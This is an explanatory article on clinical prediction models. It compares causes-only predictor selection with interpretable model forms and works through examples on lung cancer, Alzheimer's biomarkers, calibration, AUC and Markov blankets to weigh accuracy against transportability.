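# Causal variables and interpretable models in medical machine learning: can accuracy be kept?

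## What are causal variables and interpretable models?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of a health outcome. These facts, called predictors or features, can include age, blood pressure, a gene variant, a symptom or the pixels of a scan. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients with known outcomes, and doctors then use it on patients whose outcome is still unknown. Familiar examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and the FRAX tool for osteoporotic fractures. There are many others. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, cites at least 731 studies of covid-19 models from the first twelve months of the pandemic alone.

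Traditionally, developers built these models with statistical methods such as logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a predictor, and each b is a number estimated by fitting the model to data. Developers now also use more flexible machine learning methods, such as neural networks, which pass weighted sums through successive layers and may have millions of weights.

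Some researchers want to restrict which models doctors may use on patients. One proposal, the causes-only rule, would limit a model's inputs to variables that influence the outcome, chiefly because its supporters expect such a model to keep working at a new hospital. A separate proposal would require that a person be able to follow the model's calculation, so that someone can catch its mistakes. A model can satisfy either proposal without satisfying the other, though they are easy to confuse because both seem to require that a model "make sense".

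### Diagnosis and prognosis

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now. A prognostic model estimates the probability of an event within a stated period, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Statisticians use "prediction" for both, so a prediction need not concern the future, as *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* points out. A doctor may use a diagnostic probability to order further tests or to reassure someone whose symptoms are probably harmless, and a prognostic one to plan treatment or lifestyle changes.

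Diagnosing a current disease and predicting a future one also differ in the data available to a model. A growing tumour can cause a cough, which a diagnostic model can use. A disease that has not yet begun has no symptoms to record, and *Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure* treats this as the main practical difference between the two tasks. A ban on using effects of the outcome therefore mostly affects diagnosis.

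### Causes, effects and confounders

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based Feature Selection*, illustrate the idea with lung cancer. A cut-down version, with one arrow added, needs only three variables:

smoking → lung cancer → cough
smoking → cough

Suppose the outcome is lung cancer. Smoking is a causal variable because an arrow leads from it to the outcome. It is also a direct cause, or parent, of lung cancer because no other variable lies between them. Cough is an anti-causal variable because the arrow runs from lung cancer to cough.

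Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, called inferring a cause from its effect "anticausal prediction", and remarked that it may look unnatural but is found throughout machine learning. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits infers which digit the writer intended from the ink, which is an effect of that intention. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anticausal, because the disease causes the symptoms. For Alzheimer's disease, Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, contrasted the APOE ε4 gene variant, a known cause of the disease, with the concentration of tau protein in the spinal fluid, which the disease alters.

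The remaining arrow in the diagram runs from smoking to cough, because smoke irritates the airways and many smokers cough without having cancer. This arrow makes smoking a confounder, a variable that influences both a predictor (cough) and the outcome (lung cancer) and so creates an association between them. Even if lung cancer never caused a cough, it would still be more common among people who cough, because more of them smoke. Real diseases usually have this structure since, as Piccininni and colleagues acknowledge, the risk factors for a disease typically also cause its direct effects. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) uses "confounder" differently, for things like the type of scanner, which affect a measurement but not the disease.

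Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yu and colleagues give the example of yellow fingers, which are associated with lung cancer in patient records because tobacco causes both. Allergy, another variable in their graph, is connected to lung cancer only because both cause coughing. Knowing that a coughing patient has an allergy can still improve the diagnosis, because the allergy may explain the cough, which makes cancer less likely. The causes-only rule excludes yellow fingers, allergy and coughing.

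Real predictors are harder to sort than these. PLCOm2012, a widely used prognostic model, estimates the risk that a current or former smoker will develop lung cancer within six years. According to *Screening for lung cancer with computed tomography*, its predictors include cigarettes smoked per day and years of smoking, which are clearly causes. They also include level of education, which more plausibly stands in for unmeasured causes, and low body mass index, which in some people might be an early effect of an undiagnosed tumour. So even a prognostic model can contain predictors that a strict reading of the rule would exclude.

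### Interpretable models, opaque models and explanations

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow. For example, a score might give two points for coughing up blood, one for a cough of more than three weeks and one for unexplained weight loss, with a printed table that converts the total into a risk. A doctor can calculate the score by hand and see why a patient scored three. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. For tables of data with meaningful columns, she often looks for sparsity (few terms), because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

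An opaque model, or black box, is one whose calculation is too complex to follow or which its owner keeps secret. Publishing a secret model ends the secrecy, but a complex model can remain opaque after it is published. Readers given the million weights of a neural network, for example, would understand its calculation little better than before.

There is no sharp line between interpretable and opaque models, and the type of algorithm alone does not determine how interpretable a model is. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) call the division into glass boxes and black boxes a false dichotomy. They note that a logistic regression with hundreds of predictors can be too complex for anyone to understand, while a suitably constrained neural network can be easy to understand, and that much depends on the reader. Rudin also describes interpretability as a spectrum.

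A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to explain an opaque model's output after the fact. SHAP, a common method, assigns each predictor a contribution to a prediction, and these contributions always add up to the difference between that prediction and the average. If the average predicted risk is 10% and one patient's is 30%, SHAP might assign 12 of the 20 extra percentage points to smoking, 6 to cough and 2 to age.

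Rudin argues that adding an explanation to an opaque model does not make the model interpretable. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, so the original would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which patients those are.

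A rule can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts criminal reoffending from age and criminal record but not race. Because age and criminal record both correlate with race in the data, a rule that cites race could match the model's predictions fairly well while wrongly implying that the model uses race.

SHAP avoids part of this criticism because its numbers sum to the model's actual prediction. But they explain the prediction for only one patient and do not give the rule by which the model would have treated the same cough in an older non-smoker. Carriero and colleagues also warn that post-hoc methods tend to lose strong interactions between predictors. A doctor can see from a SHAP chart which inputs contributed most to the prediction, but cannot use the chart to calculate the prediction from those inputs.

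### Two measures of accuracy

Researchers usually measure how well a model ranks patients by its AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC or the c statistic). This is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model predicts risks of 40% and 10% for two patients with lung cancer, and 20%, 5% and 2% for three patients without it. There are six pairs of one patient with cancer and one without, and the model ranks five of them correctly. It is wrong only when the patient with cancer is at 10% and the one without is at 20%, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

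Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients and 10 of them have the disease, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 5 do, its estimate is twice the true risk.

Neither measure can replace the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model for ovarian tumours that has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same, but women who almost certainly have cancer would then appear to need no major surgery.

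The problem also occurs in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular models on 2 million British patients. By AUC alone, NICE Framingham was very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

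### Why the two demands are independent

A model can be accurate on both measures, and come with an explanation, without containing much causal information. Carriero and colleagues built a simulation to show this. In it, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure, age and diabetes all cause kidney disease. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. They trained a machine learning model on the smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin use of 20,000 simulated hospital patients, but left out diabetes. On another 100,000 simulated patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80.

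The SHAP values would nonetheless mislead anyone who read them as causes. Insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys in this example, had the strongest association with the disease. Smoking, a true cause, contributed least because blood pressure already carried its information. Higher age appeared to lower the risk because the data included only people in hospital, where older people are often there for other reasons. Carriero and colleagues stress that a transparent model would not have helped, since its visible weights would still describe associations. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a regression table as a causal effect.

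Readability and causal inputs therefore vary separately, and lung cancer offers an example for each combination:

| | Any useful predictor, symptoms included | Causes only |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | A points score for cough, coughed-up blood and weight loss | A screening rule on age and smoking history |
| **Opaque** | A neural network fed the whole patient record | A neural network fed only smoking history, genes and other causes |

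*Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a yearly lung scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years (for example, a pack a day for 20 years) and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Anyone can apply this rule without a computer, and its inputs are causes if one counts age as a cause, as *From Signals to Causes* does.

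The closest real example of the network fed the whole record is the algorithm in *Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs’ clinical notes*. It used all the medical information in family doctors' files, while earlier methods used a fixed list of variables. Its developers report that it could identify patients four months earlier.

A neural network can be trained using only causes of the outcome as inputs. A person or a language model can select these inputs before training, but the selection does not make the network's calculation any easier to read. *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for clinical prognosis, includes a prompt that instructs a language model to select features with a causal relationship to the outcome and leave out its consequences. However, the same prompt defines direct causes as features that "directly cause or strongly predict the outcome". Symptoms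 can be strong predictors too, so this definition admits some of the consequences that the prompt excludes.

A diagnostic model that uses only the causes of a disease can estimate a patient's prior risk, but it can't update that estimate with symptoms, which are effects of the disease. *Is symptom-based diagnosis of lung cancer possible?* (Okoli, Kostopoulou and Delaney, 2018) separates prior risk, which depends on factors such as smoking and age, from the presenting symptoms, and then combines them. Suppose the prior risk is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the patient has a symptom five times as common in people with the cancer as in people without it. The symptom raises the odds to 5 to 99, a risk of nearly 5%, while a model limited to causes would still estimate 1%.

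*Early symptoms and sensations as predictors of lung cancer* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It describes a questionnaire for patients whose doctors had referred them on suspicion of the disease. Symptoms alone gave an AUC of 0.736, background variables such as smoking, age and past illnesses gave 0.652, and both together gave 0.767. These figures are only a hint, because the test set had 73 people and some of the background variables are not causes. The referral may also have reduced the contribution of smoking, if doctors had already considered it when deciding whom to refer.

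Two questions follow from the table. How much accuracy does a model lose when its developers keep its form but restrict its predictors to causes? And how much does it lose when they keep its predictors but make its form interpretable? Researchers need to measure both losses in AUC and in calibration, and in more than one setting. They can test a model on new patients from the population that supplied its training data (internal validation) or on patients from another hospital, region or period (external validation). In external validation, the data may differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift, and a model that maintains its performance despite this has good transportability. Comparing a short causal score with a neural network that uses the whole patient record changes both the inputs and the form, so it cannot show which restriction reduced accuracy.

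## Why do some researchers want prediction models built only from causes?

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and working habits, so a model that predicts well in one hospital may predict badly in another. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program widely used in US emergency departments. When outside researchers tested it on one group of patients, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and still gave frequent false alarms. Bhasker and colleagues blame such failures on models that learn superficial, site-specific correlations, although a poor result alone does not show which predictors were at fault.

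Many researchers favor causal predictors because they expect a cause to affect a disease in much the same way everywhere. They disagree about how strict to be. Some would exclude all non-causal predictors, while others would only discourage a model from relying on them. A more permissive group uses causal knowledge to choose predictors but will keep a symptom if its relationship to the disease seems stable. Still others want causal knowledge mainly to predict what would happen to a patient under a given treatment.

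### Why a cause should predict in the same way everywhere

The argument starts from the principle of independent mechanisms. Piccininni and colleagues describe a causal process as a chain of mechanisms, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Changing one mechanism, or its input, leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. They point out that medicine already relies on this idea whenever a doctor intervenes. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure assumes that the drug will not also change how the arteries respond to pressure.

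For a cause and an effect with no confounder, there are two ways to write the probability of seeing them together:

P(cause, effect) = P(cause) × P(effect | cause)

P(cause, effect) = P(effect) × P(cause | effect)

The vertical bar means "given". Both equations are always true, but only the first follows the order in which the events happened. P(cause) is how common the cause is, and P(effect | cause) describes the mechanism by which the cause produces the effect. According to the principle, neither contains any information about the other, so a new hospital can have a different P(cause) and the same mechanism.

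The two factors in the second equation usually change together. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect)

If a cause is more common in a new hospital, P(cause | effect) will generally be different there, even though the mechanism linking the cause to its effect is the same. A model that predicts a disease from a symptom estimates this probability, since the disease causes the symptom, so its estimates probably won't hold in the new hospital. A model that predicts a disease from its cause estimates P(effect | cause), which should stay the same.

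### Two predictors of Alzheimer's disease

Piccininni and colleagues illustrate this with two diagnostic models for Alzheimer's disease, each with a single predictor. One uses the APOE ε4 gene variant, a cause of the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have the disease, and that carriers make up 20% of the original population and 40% of a second one. The disease is more common in the second population (18% instead of 14%), but the model's predictions of 30% and 10% are still correct. If the gene's effect also differed in the second population, knowing the number of carriers would not tell us how, so the original model would remain the best one available.

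The other model uses a high concentration of tau protein in the spinal fluid, which the disease produces. Suppose that 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it have high tau, in both populations. Only the frequency of the disease differs:

| Per 1,000 people | Original population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 300 |
| With the disease and high tau | 80 | 240 |
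| Without the disease but with high tau | 90 | 70 |
| Risk given high tau | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |

A model trained on the original population would estimate a 47% risk for people with high tau in the second population, when their actual risk was 77%. The model is badly calibrated there even though the disease affects tau in the same way in both populations.

A hospital that knew how common the disease was among its own patients could correct this error with Bayes' rule. The correction would fail if the hospital's laboratory also measured tau differently, because the 80% and 10% would then be wrong too. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish a change in how common a disease is from a change in how it produces a symptom, and consider the second more serious for a model that relies on the symptom.

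Both examples are deliberately simple. Piccininni and colleagues assume that there are no confounders and define Alzheimer's disease by the brain process, whereas doctors' diagnostic criteria usually include some of its effects. They also note that a model using an effect might transport better if the disease and the effect shared causes.

### The worst case

With many variables, the argument concerns the outcome and all its direct causes. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, explain that as long as the mechanism producing the outcome is fixed, the probability of the outcome given its direct causes should not vary when other parts of the system change. Bhasker and colleagues write this as

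Pᵉ(Y | X_S) = Pᵉ′(Y | X_S)

where Y is the outcome, X_S is the set of selected predictors, and e and e′ are any two environments, such as two hospitals.

A model using all the direct causes therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error. For example, suppose a disease's severity is Y = X + U, where X is a measured cause and U is random variation. A blood test for the disease gives K = Y + V, where V is measurement error. U and V are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best prediction from the cause alone is X, which has a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both the cause and the blood test is the average of X and K, which has a mean squared error of 0.5.

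Now suppose that a new hospital's machine reads d units too high. The model that uses only the cause still has an error of 1. For the model that uses both, the error becomes (2 + d²)/4:

| Machine reads too high by | Cause only | Cause and blood test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 |

If d can be arbitrarily large, so can this error. No other way of using the blood test can guarantee a lower error than predicting from the cause alone, because in one of the possible new hospitals the machine prints random numbers. The best any model can do there is to predict from the cause, with an error of 1. Every model therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1, and the error of the model that uses only the cause never exceeds 1.

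However, the guarantee is about the worst possible hospital. The model that also uses the blood test is more accurate in any hospital where the machine is off by less than about 1.4 units.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* by noting that an effect of the outcome can also have other causes. In their example, good wine costs more, so price helps to predict quality, but price also depends on the market. A model trained on prices in one market may therefore misjudge the same bottle in another. Testing the model on held-back data would not reveal the problem, because those data come from the same market.

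### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the model includes every direct cause of the outcome, which Machlanski and colleagues say researchers can rarely claim in practice. A model might predict lung cancer from smoking without any record of exposure to asbestos. It would underestimate smokers' risk in a shipbuilding town, even though tobacco and asbestos affect the lungs there just as they do elsewhere. A badly measured cause creates a similar problem. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on body mass index measured in a clinic but then given figures that patients report themselves.

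The mechanism that produces the outcome and the definition of the outcome must also be the same everywhere. Butler and colleagues note that when doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, they switched from defining sepsis by signs of inflammation to defining it by failing organs. The label then applied to a different group of patients. A model that predicted the old label from its causes would have had no special protection against this change.

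Selection can also distort the relationship. Butler and colleagues describe a hospital that admits people for either heart failure or severe asthma. If the two conditions are unrelated in the general population, admitted patients without asthma will tend to have worse heart failure, because that is why they were admitted. Asthma then appears to protect against readmission for heart failure, and how strong the effect looks depends on the hospital's admission policy.

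The practical case for using only causes also depends on hospitals differing substantially. Machlanski and colleagues point out that when the differences are small, a model that uses non-causal associations may keep its advantage, and that some of these associations may be stable across every hospital where the model will be used. They wrote partly in response to a 2024 comparison by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, in which models restricted to causes did worse in new settings than models that used all available variables.

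### Deciding which variables are causes

This only helps if researchers can tell which predictors are causes, and that can be hard. For example, three of the four researchers who presented tau as an effect in 2020 later co-wrote *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues, 2023), which drew a causal graph of 16 predictors and listed tau among the direct causes of the outcome.

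The two graphs need not contradict each other, because the outcome is Alzheimer's disease in the first and cognitive impairment in the second. If the disease alters tau before the patient's thinking deteriorates, tau can be an effect of the disease and a cause of the impairment. In a third graph, from Butler and colleagues, the outcome is severe dementia in two years' time. The loss of nerve cells causes both the dementia and a form of tau called p-tau217, and neither of these causes the other. The causes-only rule would therefore admit tau under one of these graphs and exclude it under the other two.

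Fehr and colleagues took the arrows in their graph from published research, tested the graph against data on 1,737 people, and added 13 arrows where the graph and the data disagreed. Some conflicts remained that they could not explain, and they acknowledge that no data can confirm such a graph. One arrow makes the volume inside the skull an effect of cognitive impairment, which is odd because skull size hardly changes in adulthood.

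With medical images, the causal direction can depend on how the outcome was recorded. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the recorded diagnosis would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A dermatologist who calls a mole "suspicious" from a picture might have called an edited picture "benign", so the image is a cause of that label. If the outcome is a biopsy result, editing the picture would not change it. The picture is then an anti-causal predictor, because the cancer affects how the mole looks. Radiologists' reports are harder to classify, because a radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

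### How strictly researchers apply the argument

Li and colleagues come closest to stating the causes-only rule. Their method requires data that include all the direct causes of the outcome and exclude anything the outcome affects. They call leaving out these effects "a sound suggestion".

Even so, Li and colleagues accept that a model built on the outcome's Markov blanket is both accurate and robust if researchers can observe the whole blanket. The blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the lung cancer example, it contains smoking, cough and allergy (another cause of coughing) but not yellow fingers. In the blood test example above, if the hospital knows that its machine reads four units too high, the model can subtract four and keep its error at 0.5. Li and colleagues object to using effects because researchers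 often can't observe everything that influences them.

The unqualified rule that prediction models should use only causes seems easier to find in the writing of its critics than in that of its supporters. Machlanski and colleagues, who work at the UK's Causality in Healthcare AI Hub, call it a "naïve interpretation" of causal theory, a description they credit to Nastl and Hardt.

Bhasker and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban. They worry that a strict causal selection would discard biomarkers that are not causes but are very informative. In their method, an algorithm first uses patterns in the data to list the predictors that might be causes. The developers then train the model to minimise

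prediction error + λ × reliance on predictors outside the list

The method measures how much the model relies on an input by multiplying the prediction's sensitivity to that input by the input's size. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large λ lets the model use almost nothing outside the list. In a simulated test on high blood pressure, a smaller λ recovered most of the accuracy lost with a large one.

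The list also includes predictors that share an unmeasured cause with the outcome. For example, yellow fingers and cancer share smoking as a cause, which might not have been recorded. Bhasker and colleagues include these predictors because they can stand in for the missing cause. But the invariance argument gives no reason to expect yellow fingers to predict cancer equally well in a hospital where smokers use filters or wear gloves.

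Piccininni and colleagues argue that causes transport better, but they recommend using the Markov blanket to choose predictors, and so would include effects of the disease. Butler and colleagues decide case by case, looking for predictors that are stable, whether or not they are causes. In their dementia example, the available predictors are p-tau217 and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means severe dementia is probably close. Others prescribe it at the first signs. A model trained at the first kind of clinic would greatly overestimate the risk at the second.

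Butler and colleagues therefore drop the prescription and keep p-tau217, which they expect to be stable. The causes-only rule would exclude both because, in their account, the loss of nerve cells leads to the prescription, the biomarker and the dementia. They would consider keeping the prescription if the expected loss of accuracy in new clinics were small, or if data from a new clinic let them adjust for its policy.

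*Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) describes a discussion at a 2024 symposium in which participants observed that fully causal models are often robust but less accurate than they could be. They proposed a compromise in which hospitals might share the causal part of a model and each add correlations learned from its own patients.

### Treatment, plausibility and fairness

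Causal predictors may also help people decide what to change. Li and colleagues imagine someone who knows their risk of a heart attack and wants to know which change of diet or habits would reduce it most. If a model uses all the direct causes of heart attacks and none of the effects, one can change a single input and keep the rest fixed. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, the resulting change in the prediction is the direct effect of that input. This works even for an opaque model, because it depends on which inputs the model uses.

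A direct effect can be misleading, though. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation of kidney disease, smoking caused harm by raising blood pressure. A model of direct effects would hold blood pressure fixed and so estimate that giving up smoking makes no difference.

Models that include non-causes can give worse advice. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) gives a simulated example from outside medicine where models gave a lot of weight to "personnel", a variable that had no effect on the outcome. The models did well on ordinary test data but poorly when the researchers used them to predict what would happen if the inputs changed.

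Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, argue that doctors need models that predict the result of giving a treatment, which can differ from the usual result among patients who received it. They cite models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them early and aggressively. Restricting such a model to causes might not remove asthma, since asthma affects survival by prompting that treatment. Mesinovic and colleagues accept that ordinary prediction is enough for many other tasks, such as recognising tumours in images, so they do not argue that every model should be built only from causes.

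Clinicians may also find causal models more plausible. Piccininni and colleagues report that doctors are reluctant to use models unless they can interpret them to some degree. The researchers think an explicit causal graph helps. Mesinovic and colleagues want models whose mechanisms clinicians can compare with what they know of biology. They also warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal language without rigorous evidence, which could make a wrong model more persuasive.

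Mesinovic and colleagues also hope that causal models will be fairer, because a causal graph can help separate legitimate predictors from stand-ins for race or poverty. They cite a widely used American algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. It treated the cost of care as a measure of need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. This example gives little support to a ban on non-causal predictors, because the main fault was that the algorithm predicted costs instead of illness. A model that used only the causes of high costs could have had the same bias.

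### The Causality in Healthcare AI Hub

The Causality in Healthcare AI Hub (CHAI) is a British research network whose members include both Machlanski and colleagues and Butler and colleagues. The University of Edinburgh leads the network, with co-leads at Manchester, Exeter, Imperial College London, University College London and King's College London, according to Edinburgh's *CHAI AI Hub* page. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funds it. The network runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2029, according to Imperial College London's *CHAI* page.

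The CHAI Hub aims to develop "fully explainable causal AI platforms" for preventing, diagnosing and treating disease. It expects that combining theory with data will make models more transportable, explainable and fair. It works with clinicians, patients, companies and policy makers, and plans to train researchers and encourage the health industry to adopt causal methods.

The Hub's publicity makes stronger claims about causal AI than its members' research does. The University of Edinburgh describes causal AI as the key to robust and trustworthy AI, but Butler and colleagues say that a causal approach does not handle every shift in the data and that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

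## What accuracy is lost when a model may use only causes?

Limiting a model to causes usually makes it less accurate for patients like those in its training data, because the effects of a disease help identify who has it. The loss tends to be largest when a model diagnoses a current disease, and can be close to zero when it predicts an event many years away.

### The Markov blanket

If a model has an outcome's whole Markov blanket (its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects), no other variable can improve its prediction. In symbols,

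P(Y | blanket, V) = P(Y | blanket)

where Y is the outcome and V is any variable outside the blanket.

The reason is that a causal graph splits the probability of all the facts about a patient into a product. As Yu and colleagues explain, the product has one factor for each variable, and each factor depends only on that variable and its direct causes. For the lung cancer graph with allergy and yellow fingers included, the product is

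P(smoking) × P(allergy) × P(yellow fingers | smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(cough | cancer, smoking, allergy)

To find the probability that a particular patient has cancer, one calculates this product with cancer present and again with cancer absent, then compares the two results. The first three factors do not involve cancer, so they are the same both times and cancel out. This leaves

P(cancer | all other variables) ∝ P(cancer | smoking) × P(cough | cancer, smoking, allergy)

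where ∝ means "is proportional to". The remaining predictors are smoking, cough and allergy, which are the blanket. Yellow fingers drop out because they add nothing once the model knows whether the patient smokes. A causes-only model uses the first factor and discards the second.

This assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables in the graph. If the data left out smoking, yellow fingers would again help predict the outcome.

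Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* that, under standard assumptions, any set of predictors that achieves the lowest possible squared error must contain the whole Markov blanket. If developers leave out an effect, adding more patients to the training data won't remove the resulting error. An unnecessary predictor does less harm because the error it adds shrinks as the data grow. By Wan and colleagues' formula for linear regression, adding 40 useless predictors to 10 useful ones raises the squared error by about 4% with 1,000 patients, but only 0.4% with 10,000.

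### An example with smoking and a test

Suppose that 30% of people smoke, and that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a certain disease. A test for the disease is positive in 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't, whether or not they smoke. Among 10,000 people, 950 have the disease:

| Group | People | With the disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, positive test | 780 | 540 | 69% |
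| Non-smokers, positive test | 980 | 315 | 32% |
| Smokers, negative test | 2,220 | 60 | 2.7% |
| Non-smokers, negative test | 6,020 | 35 | 0.6% |

A model that uses only smoking, the cause, can predict just two risks, 20% and 5%. If we pair a random person who has the disease with a random person who doesn't, the model gives the person with the disease a higher risk in 46% of pairs and gives both the same risk in 44%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.46 + 0.22 = 0.68. Adding the test raises the AUC to 0.93, with 89% of pairs ranked correctly and 8% tied. The test alone would give 0.90, so in this example the effect predicts the disease much better than the cause does.

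Both models are perfectly calibrated, since 20% of smokers actually have the disease. But the smoking model puts people with very different risks into the same group. If doctors investigated everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they would investigate 3,000 people using the smoking model and find 600 cases. Using the model with both predictors, they would investigate only 1,760 people and find 855 cases.

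The difference also shows in the squared error, the average squared gap between each person's predicted risk and their actual disease status (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy). Predicting the average risk of 9.5% for everyone gives an error of 0.086. Predicting from smoking alone reduces it only to 0.081, while adding the test reduces it to 0.047.

*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) simulated a similar case with one cause and one effect of the outcome. The model that used both was more accurate, but only the model that used the cause alone stayed the same across two settings. Nastl and Hardt's comparison addressed the separate question of whether such stability makes up for the lost accuracy in new hospitals.

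### A simulation with 100,000 datasets

Piccininni and colleagues tested the Markov blanket on simulated data. They generated 100,000 datasets, each with 25 variables and 10,000 observations, from random causal graphs. In each dataset, they picked one variable at random as a yes-or-no outcome and built eight prediction tools from the other 24. These included three penalised versions of logistic regression (lasso, ridge and elastic net), which shrink the weights to avoid fitting noise, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

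The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. They could calculate it for all eight tools in 62,159 datasets:

| Prediction tool | Average number of predictors | Mean calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Markov blanket | 4.1 | 1.96 |
| Logistic regression, all variables connected to the outcome | 20.8 | 1.97 |
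| Logistic regression, all variables | 24 | 1.98 |
| Elastic net | 24 | 1.99 |
| Lasso | 24 | 2.00 |
| Logistic regression, direct causes only | 1.9 | 2.21 |
| Ridge | 24 | 3.89 |
| Random forest | 24 | 4.05 |

The model with only direct causes had an error a quarter of a percentage point larger than the blanket model's. It was better calibrated in 7.8% of the datasets and worse or equal in the rest. The two models are identical whenever the outcome has no effects.

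This small difference probably understates what the causes-only model lost. Calibration does not measure how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients, as the smoking example shows, and Piccininni and colleagues did not compare AUCs, which do. They also generated each outcome from its causes with a logistic formula, so a logistic model of those causes had the right form and should have been well calibrated with enough data.

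The comparison also leaves out the cases where the rule loses the most accuracy. In 37,272 of the original 100,000 datasets, the outcome had no causes among the other variables, so the researchers could not assess a causes-only model. In 29,240 of these, the outcome had effects that the blanket model could use.

The results for the blanket are more encouraging, since about four well-chosen predictors did as well as all 24. However, the researchers knew the true graph, and the simulated data had simple relationships, with no interactions or measurement error. Piccininni and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to meet these conditions.

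### Diagnosis and long-range prognosis

The causes-only rule is most restrictive in diagnosis, where it excludes symptoms, many laboratory values and most signs of disease on a scan. Castro and colleagues describe a team that wants to diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans, using laboratory analysis of tissue to confirm the diagnosis. Because the cancer changes the scan, a strict version of the rule would exclude the entire image. The model could then use only factors such as age and inherited risk. It could estimate who was likely to develop prostate cancer but could not detect which patients had a visible tumour.

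The rule might also prevent developers from using some of their data. Hospitals often have many scans but few confirmed diagnoses. When a disease affects the image, scans from patients who have it may cluster together, and a model can learn from this even without the diagnoses. When the predictors are causes, the principle of independent mechanisms implies that extra records without outcomes should help much less. Castro and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically tested this difference on medical images.

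In long-range prognosis, today's records contain no effects of the future event. Suppose the test in the smoking example detects the disease only once it is present, and doctors want to predict who will develop it in the next ten years. Among people who are healthy today, 10% will test positive regardless of their future risk, so leaving out the test does not reduce accuracy.

Even so, a prognostic model can lose accuracy under the rule if its records omit an important cause. Suppose the records omit smoking but include yellow fingers, which are found in half of smokers and no non-smokers. If the ten-year risks are again 20% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers, a causes-only model has no predictors and must give everyone the average risk of 9.5%, for an AUC of 0.5. A model that uses yellow fingers gives a risk of 20% to people who have them and about 8% to everyone else, for an AUC of 0.59.

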